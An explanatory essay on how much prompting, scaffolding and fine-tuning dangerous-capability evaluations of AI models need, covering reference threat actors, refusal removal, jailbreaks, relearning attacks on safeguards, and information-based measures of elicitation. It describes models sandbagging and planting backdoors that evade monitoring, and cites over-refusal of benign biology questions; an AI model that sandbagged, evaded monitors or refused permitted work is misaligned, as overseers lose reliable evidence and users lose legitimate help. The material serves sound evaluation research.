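# Elicitation standards for dangerous-capability evaluations: how much training and fine-tuning counts as a fair test

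## What is a dangerous-capability test, and why must the model be helped to do its best?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do a hazardous task, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. AI companies run these tests on their own models before release. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run them too, as do independent groups such as METR, which studies what AI systems can do without human help, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. The companies use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs.

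An unprepared model may refuse a task, misuse a tool, or give up with most of its time left, so testers learn little about what it could do for someone who had prepared it well. Testers therefore use prompting, tools, running time and extra training to bring out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a test records and the score that more or better elicitation would reach. Testers can't measure this gap from the test alone, so they can't tell from a low score whether the model lacks the capability or needed better elicitation.

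### From a feared harm to a decision

Testers can't stage the disaster they fear, so they test the system on tasks that stand in for parts of it. Beth Barnes, METR's co-founder, explained how her team designs these tasks to the podcaster Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. The team starts with a story of how something very bad might happen, such as an AI system keeping itself running on computers its owners don't control. The team then asks what the system would have to do along the way. It would need computing power, and might have to pay criminals for servers while a government tried to stop it. The team turns that activity into a task it can run legally and repeat, and then creates a larger number of shorter, cheaper tasks because one long task gives a noisy result, though each step loses some realism.

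A dangerous-capability test is a proxy for real-world ability. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, illustrates this with a geography question. Naming the capital of Laos from memory and picking it from a list of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane are both evidence of someone's knowledge of geography, but of different kinds. Similarly, a model's success at finding errors planted in a published laboratory protocol does not show that it can help a person rescue a failed experiment.

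The proxy tasks then have to yield a score. In an example protocol for testing how well models work on their own, METR (2024) sorted tasks into levels by the time they take a person. Level 0 holds tasks of one to four minutes, and each level after that is four times as long, up to level 6, where a task takes weeks of working time. The tester averages the model's success rate within each level, adds the averages to get a total *L*, and converts the total into a "horizon" in hours:

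$$H = \frac{4^{L}}{60}$$

Suppose a model succeeds every time at level 0, then 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the time at the next four levels, and never above that. These success rates add up to 3.34, and the model's horizon is about 1.7 hours. The horizon is roughly the task length at which the model's failures on shorter tasks balance its successes on longer ones.

METR's tester next raises the score to allow for what more elicitation or a larger training run might add, then compares the result with thresholds. Each threshold applies to an action, such as keeping the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), releasing the model, or building a more powerful successor. At the time, METR was prepared to defend only one threshold. If the measured horizon was below an hour, it thought none of these actions was likely to carry a risk of catastrophe above 0.1%.

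OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, is a current example. One feared harm is that the model helps someone misuse a virus, and one proxy for that is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about virus research and laboratory work. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61%, excluding questions it refused, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. OpenAI sets its own thresholds, High and Critical, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups many of its evaluations by the threshold they inform. OpenAI rated the model High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

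InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that two months before the cybersecurity rating, expert-led testers had watched an earlier model find unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and build working attacks on them.

A developer can decide to apply stricter safeguards before a test gives a clear result. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 under a stricter tier of safeguards, a step its *Claude 4.1 System Card* describes as precautionary.

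### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for a separate assessment of propensity, which is what a model tends to do. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* includes one result of each kind, and neither can substitute for the other. On capability, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. To test propensity, OpenAI gave it difficult or impossible tasks to see whether it would go beyond the target it had permission to touch. It did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards.

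A refusal doesn't show whether a model could have done the task. One of SecureBio's tasks asks a model to get a dangerous order past the screening that DNA suppliers use. Every version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its production safeguards on refused every request, but a version without the biological safeguards scored 69.8%. The finished version of Claude Opus 5 also refused in a test of whether it could run an online influence campaign. When Anthropic tested a helpful-only version, one trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones, it fell well short of running such a campaign alone. Testers could learn that the first model had a strong ability and the second a weak one only by removing the refusals.

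In guidelines published alongside its protocol, METR (2024) gave three reasons to count an ability even if the released model won't use it. Someone may steal the weights, or the developer may publish them, and whoever obtains them can then retrain the model. Even if the weights stay secure, a great many people will try a great many prompts on a widely used model. And a developer could adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability, which is harder to do when the testers actively try to bring that ability out. How much elicitation is enough depends on which of these people the testers should try to match.

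### The means of elicitation, from shallow to deep

The least invasive way to draw out a model's abilities is to change the prompt. Davidson (2023) gives the example of asking a model to "think step-by-step", which gets it to write out its reasoning before it answers.

Testers can also help a model by giving it a scaffold, a program around the model that provides tools, memory and repeated steps. With a command line, a model can run the code it has just written, read the error message and try again. When METR tested an early GPT-4, it had no time to build a decent web browser for the model, so a person acted as the browser, describing pages and clicking buttons on request. Barnes reasoned that somebody would soon build the real tool. If every task failed for lack of a browser, the team would learn nothing about whether the model could do the rest of the task.

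More running time can matter as much as better equipment. AISI has a practice network for cyberattacks called "The Last Ones", which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that no model AISI tested finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. The longest tasks are the first to exceed a fixed limit, and the worrying tasks are among them, so a tester who sets the limit too low will understate a model's ability to do them. Testers can also use running time to generate several answers and keep the best.

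Removing refusals goes further, because it usually means changing the model itself. In the DNA-screening task, for example, the released model declines, while the version with refusals removed attempts the task. METR classes a refusal as a "spurious" failure, meaning that a small amount of further training would probably remove it, so it has no bearing on ability. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for tests on a version with a negligible rate of refusals.

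In supervised fine-tuning, testers train a finished model further on example answers, called demonstrations, which it learns to imitate. They might show it a few hundred transcripts of people using a command line well. METR's guidelines treat some fine-tuning as a minimum, enough for the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal. Barnes expected fine-tuning to fix a fault in the early GPT-4, which would discuss text that wasn't in front of it. She thought the model very probably had the ability to tell whether the text was there. Her team couldn't fine-tune the model, so they corrected the mistake by hand whenever it appeared. Later models mostly stopped making it.

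Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model tries tasks, and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. In a hacking exercise, the score might depend on whether the model retrieved a hidden file from the target machine. According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), testers would go this far because the argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability is stronger if the ability does not appear even after reinforcement learning.

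Even the shallower methods can improve performance substantially. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

### METR's GPT-4 experiment

In March 2024, METR published an early attempt to measure how much such help matters, comparing several versions of GPT-4. The team assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, including repairing a server, building a small web service, estimating quantities and answering hard science questions. It had not used any of these tasks in its own development work. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens.

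The base model, GPT-4 before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, scored 5±2%. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after that further training (called post-training), scored 30±6% in the same simple scaffold. METR then supplied better prompts and tools, and had the model propose eight actions at every step while a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. The score rose to 38±6%, but the increase from 30% was not statistically significant. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

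METR noted that OpenAI's post-training had improved performance about as much as the move from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. A tester who had examined only the base model would have missed most of what GPT-4 could do. METR also drew a more reassuring but more tentative conclusion, that outsiders will find it hard to add much more capability once a developer has competently trained a model to act on its own.

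The exact figures may be too high or too low. The first jump may be too large because the team spent only a day or two trying to improve the base model's performance, and favoured tasks on which agents of this kind had some success. Other factors may make the figures too low. The tasks were not specifically dangerous, and OpenAI may have left more room for improvement on dangerous ones. METR could also fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, which offered training by imitation of examples but no reinforcement learning.

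The comforting conclusion has held up less well than the other one. In 2024 the agents' scores had levelled off by 500,000 tokens, but AISI's practice network has since required sixty times that. Today's models evidently benefit from long runs in a way GPT-4 did not, so the small gain METR found at the end is a poor guide to what a determined tester would find now. The first jump is still instructive. The figures of 5%, 30% and 38% are all for "GPT-4", and none means much without a description of what the testers did. *Frontier Lag* (2026) states the general rule that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration.

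### Two errors and what they cost

A dangerous model can be judged safe if testers do too little elicitation, even if nobody cheats. METR pointed out that a model does badly by default without proper elicitation, so a developer who wanted a low score would not even need to see the test questions. The developer may then release the model without the safeguards it needs, and other people may discover the dangerous capability later. If the weights are public by then, nobody can recall them. The Singapore Consensus holds that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and OpenAI's framework treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

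Too much elicitation can make a harmless model look dangerous, because training can teach it abilities it didn't have. Filan raised a similar worry about prompts with Barnes, suggesting that a tester who searches for exactly the right wording may have done the thinking for the model. Barnes proposed tuning on one set of tasks and scoring on another, so that only generally useful help counts. The problem is much larger with fine-tuning. A model trained on enough worked solutions to a hazardous task may then succeed at it, but this shows only that the model can learn from those solutions. If every capable model would be judged dangerous after such training, the test no longer separates the dangerous models from the rest.

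A false alarm also does harm. METR warned against "expensive action to mitigate risks that might not be present", and such action can affect ordinary users. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of a set of benign or near-boundary biology questions on 29 October 2026. A week later, apparently after a change to its safeguards, it answered 56.7%. These figures don't show that anyone had misjudged the model's abilities, but they give an idea of how much harmless work safeguards can block. If a test wrongly finds a model dangerous, its users lose that work without anyone being safer.

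A developer can lift an unnecessary restriction but can't undo a catastrophe, so METR proposed very cautious thresholds for its first protocol. When a model crossed one, the developer would usually start by pausing to build a better test, and would put off the costly safeguards until it had one. METR also recognized that this would let a company under commercial pressure replace a test it had failed with one it would pass.

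## Whose effort should the test stand in for?

Whether a test is fair depends on the claim it is meant to support. Showing that a student with an account on a service can't use its model to make a pathogen takes far less work than showing that nobody who gets hold of the model will ever make one with it. A week of careful prompting might be more than enough to support the first claim but provide almost no evidence for the second.

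These claims have different reference actors, meaning the person, group or process whose effort the testers try to match or exceed. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that nobody can reliably interpret a result without knowing which actor the testers had in mind. Two companies may seem to be measuring the same risk when one is thinking of a lone amateur and the other of a government programme. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve AI companies in April 2026 and found that they vary a great deal in how they describe the actor. Magic, a small AI developer, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Other policies mention "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without elaborating, and some describe no actor at all.

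### Capability as the best score an actor can afford

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes elicitation as a search for the score a model can reach with an amount of enhancement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". In symbols, the capability of a model *M* on a test *T*, for a reference actor *A*, is

$$C(M,T,A)=\max_{e\,\in\,E(A)} S(M,T,e)$$

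Here *e* is an elicitation method, which might be a set of prompts, a scaffold, a fine-tuning run or a combination of these. *S(M,T,e)* is the model's score on the test with that method, and *E(A)* is the set of methods the actor has the resources to use. On this definition, a model's capability on a test depends on the actor.

The formula takes the maximum because an attacker needs only one method that works. But finding that method uses up part of the attacker's budget. If testers find a prompt after a month of trying, it doesn't belong in the set for an attacker who has only a weekend, unless somebody publishes it.

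How much elicitation an actor can do depends on more than money. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in their technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, their computing power, and the subject knowledge they need to write good prompts and judge the answers. Zhang grades actors on six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Technical sophistication has five tiers, and only actors in the top two can change a model's weights themselves. Those in the lower tiers can write prompts, run a model on their own machines or build tools around it. A well-funded actor without the skill to fine-tune a model would have to hire help, and even a skilled engineer would need access to the weights.

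Time and money also limit how many attempts an actor can make. Testers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and Zhang asks whether pass@5 or pass@100 better reflects what a given actor could sustain. If a model succeeds on 2% of independent attempts, its pass@5 is about 10% and its pass@100 about 87%. The extra attempts only help an actor who can recognise the successful one. A hacker usually can, because success gives them access to the target machine, but someone with a hundred different suggestions for rescuing a virus culture may have to try them all.

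*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that there is always some way to improve a model's score, so elicitation has no natural stopping point. A budget sets one by ruling out any method that requires more resources than the actor has. But somebody still has to estimate the budget, and the Google DeepMind paper leaves open how much effort is appropriate.

### What different actors can do to a model

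Most people use a model through a service, where the company keeps the weights and can filter requests and answers. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models for dangerous capabilities, assumes an adversary with this kind of access. This person has general scientific literacy but no specialist knowledge or laboratory, and can query a commercial model repeatedly.

The user can't train the model, so testers don't need to fine-tune it on hazardous tasks. They do have to deal with refusals, because the user may find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round them. Testers can look for jailbreaks themselves, or they can take a shortcut by fine-tuning the model not to refuse and treating the result as the most a jailbreak could achieve. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the shortcut in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, using a helpful-only version of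 OpenAI's o3 to stand in for users who jailbreak the model or split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. A user who can program may also build an agent on top of the service, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) warns that the agent could be more capable than the same person working directly with the model. Testers who have that user in mind should supply a good scaffold.

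Some companies also keep a model's weights private but let customers train it through an interface. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* treats this much like publishing the weights. If Meta might release a model with a fine-tuning interface, it commits to training the model in the hazardous domain to estimate the upper limit of its capabilities. That could overstate what a customer can do, because the company chooses which kinds of training to offer and can inspect the data. In its GPT-4 experiment, METR was in the customer's position and could train the model only by imitation. A test closely matched to a malicious customer would use the training the interface permits, on whatever data that customer could get past the company's checks.

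A thief who takes the weights escapes all these restrictions and can train the model in any way that money and skill allow. The thief's likely resources depend partly on the company's security, because good security keeps the weaker thieves out. RAND, an American research organisation, sorts such attackers into five levels, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. One of the lower levels, Zhang reports, is a single skilled person with a few weeks and up to $10,000. According to Google DeepMind's policy, which Zhang quotes, the actors who would gain most from a model's help with chemical or biological weapons are unlikely to be able to steal it from behind stronger defences. Those who could steal it probably need the help less, but they can also afford serious fine-tuning. Zhang puts a dedicated computing cluster for fine-tuning at $50,000 to $1 million, and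 a large malicious training run at $1 million to $10 million.

Once a developer publishes the weights, the reference actor can be anyone. The strongest potential misuser then sets the standard, which is why Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary who had a seven-figure computing budget but could not build such a model from scratch. Publication also lets weaker actors benefit from other people's work, because one person can do the difficult training and post the result for everyone else to download. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public. A novice who could never have removed the refusals can therefore start from a model without them.

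If the claim is that a model will stay below a danger threshold until the next round of tests, the reference actor is the developer. It will usually keep training the model, and outsiders are unlikely to match its data, computing power and knowledge of the system. That training could push the model past the threshold even if nobody intends harm.

### METR's target, and the case for testing what users meet

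METR's guidelines call for a score that represents the capabilities "likely to be accessible with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", meaning improvements made after the original training. They don't specify which of these actors would make the improvements. METR expects testers to carry out only basic elicitation, then look at the remaining failures and treat the easily fixable ones as fixed.

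METR's three reasons for this target involve different actors. The first is theft or publication of the model, which would let outsiders retrain it. The second is wide use by people who can only send it prompts. The third is gaming of the test by the developer, which involves no outside adversary. A general-purpose protocol benefits from covering all three, but two competent teams could disagree widely about what is "plausible". METR described its own recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

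A company that sells access through an interface might object to most of this. Its customers will never have access to the weights, so it could argue for testing the product they use, with its refusals and filters in place. GPT-6.2 Astra's high score on SecureBio's DNA-screening task came from a version its ordinary users don't have, and restrictions based on that score could block a lot of their legitimate work.

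I would accept this for one narrow claim, that the service as it stands today gives its users little dangerous help.

For that claim, testers can skip fine-tuning the model on hazardous tasks if customers can't train it. But to decide how heavily to guard the weights, the company also needs to know what a thief could do with them. A test with the safeguards on can't show this, or what users could do if a filter failed.

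The result may also not last. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites work by Glazunov and Brand (2024), who raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times with tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques. Users can add such tools and reasoning without changing the weights, so a company that tests only its current product may learn of an improvement after its customers do. Meta's framework calls for both measurements, typically setting a risk baseline on a version without safeguards and then assessing the risk that remains once they are in place.

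### Bounding people and bounding the model

So far the danger has come mostly from people who want to misuse a model. Josh Clymer, in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, separates this from danger that comes from the model itself. He uses "human-bounding elicitation" to mean setting an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by modifying or interacting with the model, and "generalization-bounding elicitation" to mean setting one on what the model might do because something it encounters in deployment unlocks dangerous behaviour.

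Suppose a company uses a model to write its internal software and worries that the model will plant backdoors, hidden weaknesses that let an intruder in. No outsider is involved, and the model may behave well throughout testing or sandbag, which means deliberately underperform. The testers therefore get a model to plant backdoors as cleverly as it can, count how many escape monitoring, and use that count to estimate the worst the company's model might do.

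Testers use much the same techniques whether they fine-tune a model because a human adversary might or because the model may be holding back (sandbagging). An adversary's budget limits how much fine-tuning they need to do in the first case, but no outsider's budget sets a limit in the second. A developer may therefore have to fine-tune a model before trusting a low score, even if no customer can train it, which weakens the case for testing only the version users get. Clymer allows that a developer who can show sandbagging is unlikely can probably make do with prompting a helpful-only model.

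### Standing in for a stronger adversary

Testers can't recruit terrorists, so they substitute people at least as dangerous, whom Clymer calls a "bounding adversary". His example is a team of 100 full-time contractors. They probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model, and each is probably more skilled, so if the contractors fail, the terrorists should fail too.

Under the budget-based definition, this works because testers who have tried something at least as effective as every method in *E(A)* can't have a lower best score than the actor. They don't have to imitate the actor's habits or guess which method the actor would choose. But a much stronger stand-in may succeed where the real actor would have failed, which gives a false alarm.

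The testers' effort is a poor stand-in for an actor's if the actor has something the testers lack. *Safety case template for frontier AI* gives the example of a state with a private database of software vulnerabilities. Fine-tuning on better data can produce a better model, so a failed attempt by testers with ordinary data is weak evidence about what that state could do. The template suggests setting the danger threshold conservatively to allow for this.

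The stand-in also becomes less adequate over time. A hundred contractors can keep up with lone attackers because they read the same published research, but only while they are still testing. A claim about published weights has to hold for years, during which other people will invent better scaffolds and training methods, so the set *E(A)* keeps growing after testing ends. According to Clymer, a developer probably can't produce a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". Such a stand-in would have to use techniques that nobody has invented yet.

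Clymer proposes forecasting improvements in elicitation methods and repeating the tests as methods advance, so that each result has to hold only until the next test. This works while the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can respond to a bad result by restricting access. Once the weights are published, the developer can still use later tests to warn people but can't recall the model. The developer therefore has to set a safety margin before release that is large enough to cover future methods.

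### One model, one biology test, three verdicts

Suppose a developer tests its new model on fixing failed virus experiments and treats a score of 60% as dangerous. Its testers try five methods. The scores, costs and budgets here are invented, though the budgets fall within Zhang's ranges.

| Method | What it requires | Cost and time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | An account | Almost nothing | 4% |
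| Jailbreaks and follow-up questions | An account | $300, five days | 35% |
| Removing refusals and adding search tools | Weights, training skill | $5,000, two weeks | 52% |
| Removing refusals, adding tools, and supervised fine-tuning on public protocols | Weights, training skill | $60,000, two months | 57% |
| Removing refusals, adding tools, and reinforcement learning on tasks written by virologists | Weights, a specialist team | $3 million, eight months | 74% |

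The best method that a student with an account, $500 and a week to spare can afford is the jailbreak, which scores 35%. The developer can defend offering the model through its guarded service. Even a much better jailbreak would probably raise the student's score to no more than about 52%, the score with refusals removed and tools added.

The next case is a criminal group that steals the weights and has $200,000, three months and some skill at training models, but no virologists. Its best score is 57%, only three points below the threshold, which leaves little room for anything the testers missed. The developer can defend keeping the model in service, provided it improves its security against theft and tests again soon.

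If the developer publishes the weights, the reference actor might be an organisation with $5 million and a year to work. Such an organisation can afford the reinforcement learning and reach 74%, so the developer should not publish the weights.

All three verdicts can be correct, because they concern different questions about the same model. But the organisation's high score doesn't necessarily mean that it gains the most. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that one model can pose very different levels of risk in the hands of a novice, an expert, a well-equipped organisation and a state, since some of them already have part of what they need. An organisation with $5 million could hire virologists. The student couldn't, but if anyone posted the organisation's trained version online, the student could download for free a model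 that scores 74%.

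## When does training draw out an ability, and when does it teach a new one?

Testers who fine-tune a model on a hazardous subject face the objection that, with enough training, almost any model would pass almost any test. A model that does badly on a test of virology knowledge will probably score much higher after the testers train it on a billion tokens of virology papers. Its score might rise even if the same papers were in its original training data, because it was trained on them more recently. The developer could then complain that the testers built the dangerous model themselves.

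The complaint relies on a difference between eliciting an ability and teaching one, which is still real despite the objection but is a matter of degree. A model that already has most of what a task requires can improve sharply after a handful of examples, while a model that lacks it usually needs far more training to supply what is missing. Relearning half-forgotten virology papers would fall somewhere in between. Testers therefore need to know how much of the ability the training supplied, and researchers have begun to measure this.

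### Counting what the training put in

Training can raise a test score whether it draws out an existing ability or teaches a new one, so the score alone can't separate the two cases. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring in bits how much information training adds.

The measure starts from a single training example, a question and its correct answer. If the model gives the correct answer probability *p* before training on the example, its loss on that example is −log₂ *p* bits. The loss is 0 if the model is certain of the right answer, 1 bit if it gives that answer a probability of one half, and 5 bits if the probability is one in 32. If two people have identical copies of the model and only one of them has the answer, the loss is the length, in bits, of the shortest message that would pass it on.

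Now let the model train on *n* examples, and record its loss on each one just before it trains on it. Plotted in order, these losses form a curve that falls as the model improves. The area under the curve is the total number of bits the answers supplied. Some of those bits may be noise that is no help with new questions. So when training is over, including any further passes through the same examples, the testers measure the model's average loss on fresh questions of the same kind and draw a horizontal line at that height. The area between the curve and the line is the excess description length, or EDL:

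$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i-L_{\text{test}}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example *i* just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final loss on fresh questions. If someone shuffles the answers at random, the model can memorise them but can't get better at new questions. The curve then stays level with the line, so memorising alone gives an EDL close to zero.

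### A toy example

Suppose a test covers 100 unrelated facts, and each question is about a random one. Every question has the same 32 answers, arranged in a circle and numbered from 1 to 32, but the instructions don't say where on the circle the numbering starts. The "uninformed" model has none of the facts, while the "informed" model has all of them and lacks only the starting point. Before training, both models give the right number a probability of 1/32, so both have a loss of 5 bits and the same poor score.

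The informed model needs one example. It already has the answers, so it can work out where the numbering starts from the number of any one of them, and its loss on every question then falls from 5 bits to 0. Its EDL is 5 bits, however many examples follow.

The uninformed model's loss is 5 bits the first time a fact appears and 0 after that. Each example has a 0.99 probability of not covering a given fact, so *n* examples cover 100(1 − 0.99ⁿ) different facts on average. For 100 examples that is 63.4 facts, which gives a total training loss of 317 bits. The model still lacks 36.6% of the facts, so its loss on fresh questions averages 1.83 bits, or 183 bits over 100 questions. Its EDL is the difference, 134 bits.

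| Training examples | Facts met by the uninformed model | Uninformed model: EDL in bits | Per example | Informed model: EDL in bits | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 2.6 | 0.26 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 134 | 1.34 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 180 | 83.6 | 271 | 1.50 | 5 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.005 |

Both models end up with perfect scores, but the informed one absorbed 5 bits and the uninformed one 500. The total can mislead if the tester stops early, because after ten examples the uninformed model has hardly learned anything and the informed model has the higher EDL. EDL per example is more informative. It falls from the start when training elicits an ability, because each further example adds less. When training teaches an ability, EDL per example can rise first, because each new fact makes the model better at fresh questions and so makes the earlier examples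 more useful. In the toy example it peaks at about 1.8 examples per fact and then falls, since by then most examples are repeats.

Donoway and colleagues report both patterns on arithmetic and reasoning tasks, in versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They also taught a model a skill the target task depends on, such as multiplication, before measuring the target task. What had looked like teaching then looked like elicitation, and the amount of information involved fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This experiment is stronger evidence than the curves alone because the researchers controlled which skills the model already had. *Bits That Count*, which applies the same measure to reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks, found that a few bits from a single example can in many cases unlock a large part of a model's maximum performance.

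EDL needs training examples of the same kind as the test questions, so it can't be applied directly to a billion tokens of papers. To use it on a dangerous capability, a tester would have to train on question-and-answer pairs instead. A model may also learn the expected answer format within a few examples, which produces an early drop that looks like elicitation even if the real learning comes later. Donoway and colleagues suggest scoring only the answer itself to avoid this.

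A low EDL doesn't show that training added nothing dangerous, because what the model learned may affect only rare questions. If training teaches a rule that saves 5 bits on 1% of questions, the average loss falls by only 0.05 bits. But that 1% might cover the one laboratory step that a novice can't get past alone.

### How few parameters are enough

Another way to limit how much training can add is to restrict how many parameters it can change. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all of a model's billions of parameters. If changing only a few dozen is enough to produce an ability, most of that ability must have been in the model beforehand, because a few dozen numbers can't contain it.

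In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway and colleagues trained only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. They then calculated the performance gap recovered, which is the share of the gap between the pretrained model's score and its score after full fine-tuning that this limited training closed. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training between a thousand and a few tens of thousands recovered 95%. Recovery followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters increased. The pattern held across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families, and for models that reason at length before answering.

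Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with reinforcement learning. They left the original weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, unchanged and trained a few extra numbers, each controlling a fixed random adjustment along directions already prominent in the weights. Training 13 such numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, from 76% to 91%. Training 120 raised it to 95%. Because 26 bytes is too little to hold a course in arithmetic, the training probably drew out an ability the model already had.

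Some of the 15-point gain from the starting score of 76% may come from the way the untrained model was set up. In a comparison across six maths benchmarks, Morris and colleagues list the same model at 88.2% on GSM8K before training, a figure they took from other researchers' work. The harder benchmarks are better evidence. The average across all six was 40.3% before training, 50.1% after training 13 numbers and 55.2% after full fine-tuning, so training 13 numbers achieved about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. Training 196 numbers achieved 87% of it.

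Supervised fine-tuning did much worse than reinforcement learning when so few parameters were trained. On GSM8K, it reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model learning by imitation has to absorb the whole demonstration, including wording irrelevant to getting the answer right. In reinforcement learning, the useful signal is only whether each attempt succeeded. With four attempts at each of 7,500 problems and three passes through the set, that signal totals at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes.

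The same ability in the same model seemed to need few trained parameters with one method and many with another. This complicates any rule such as "if it takes fewer than a thousand parameters, the ability was already there". EDL has the same weakness, since it depends on the training method as well as the model and the data. A tester who draws out an ability with little training has good evidence that it was latent, but failing to do so is much weaker evidence that it was not.

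Donoway and colleagues combine the two approaches by dividing EDL by the number of trained parameters. Above a threshold of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation, and more than 1 bit for teaching, training a small set of parameters starts to recover less of the gap than full fine-tuning does. With 10,000 trained parameters, this shortfall would start at between 100 and 1,000 bits for elicitation and above 10,000 bits for teaching. They observed this pattern in their experiments but have no settled theory of why the thresholds differ so much, so it may not hold for much larger models.

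Model size matters too. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 29 worked examples of reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek R1. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered substantial reasoning performance, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models gained little or got worse. If the examples had taught the ability, the smaller models should have gained something too, which suggests that the largest model already had it. Larger models may also simply learn faster from the same material, and this experiment can't rule that out.

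A comparison with models trained from scratch supports the same conclusion. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) describes adapting a very small pretrained language model to judge whether film reviews are positive. The model needed about 0.5% of the available directions of change, while small networks trained from scratch on other tasks needed 14% to 32%. The share was 35 to 75 times larger for the networks trained from scratch, but the pretrained figure comes from one tiny language model and one task.

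### Putting back what was never there

In all these experiments, the models probably already had the abilities being tested. To measure how much training it takes to teach a new ability, researchers need a model that certainly lacks it, and the surest way to get one is to leave the relevant material out of its original training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance*.

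The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data from which a filter had removed documents related to biological threats. The stricter version of the filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, a little over 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but much worse on questions related to biological threats.

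The researchers measured this with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of facts that stand in for more dangerous knowledge. A model can score 46% by always picking the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

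They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps (a step is one update of the weights). The filtered models resisted relearning it substantially better than models with any of the safeguards the researchers added after training. Earlier safeguards of that kind typically fail within a few hundred steps.

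The clearest comparison between a hidden ability and an absent one used harmless text. Some of the models had been through circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous material it has already learned. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned these models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the protection quickly failed and the hazardous knowledge came back. The same training did not bring out that knowledge in the filtered models. Wikipedia articles on unrelated subjects can't teach a model about biological threats, so the knowledge that returned must already have been in the weights.

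It also comes closest to testing the virology objection. The filtered models received about a third of the billion training tokens supposed in that objection, which wasn't enough to undo the filtering. So "almost any model would pass" is too strong, at least for that amount of training. But the models were small and far from state of the art, and a larger model might learn the same material faster. The attack was also cheap, taking about 17 hours on two high-end chips that would cost somewhere over $100 to rent. In Zhang's account of RAND's levels, even a lone skilled attacker may have up to $10,000, and the result doesn't show what such a person could do with that budget and better data.

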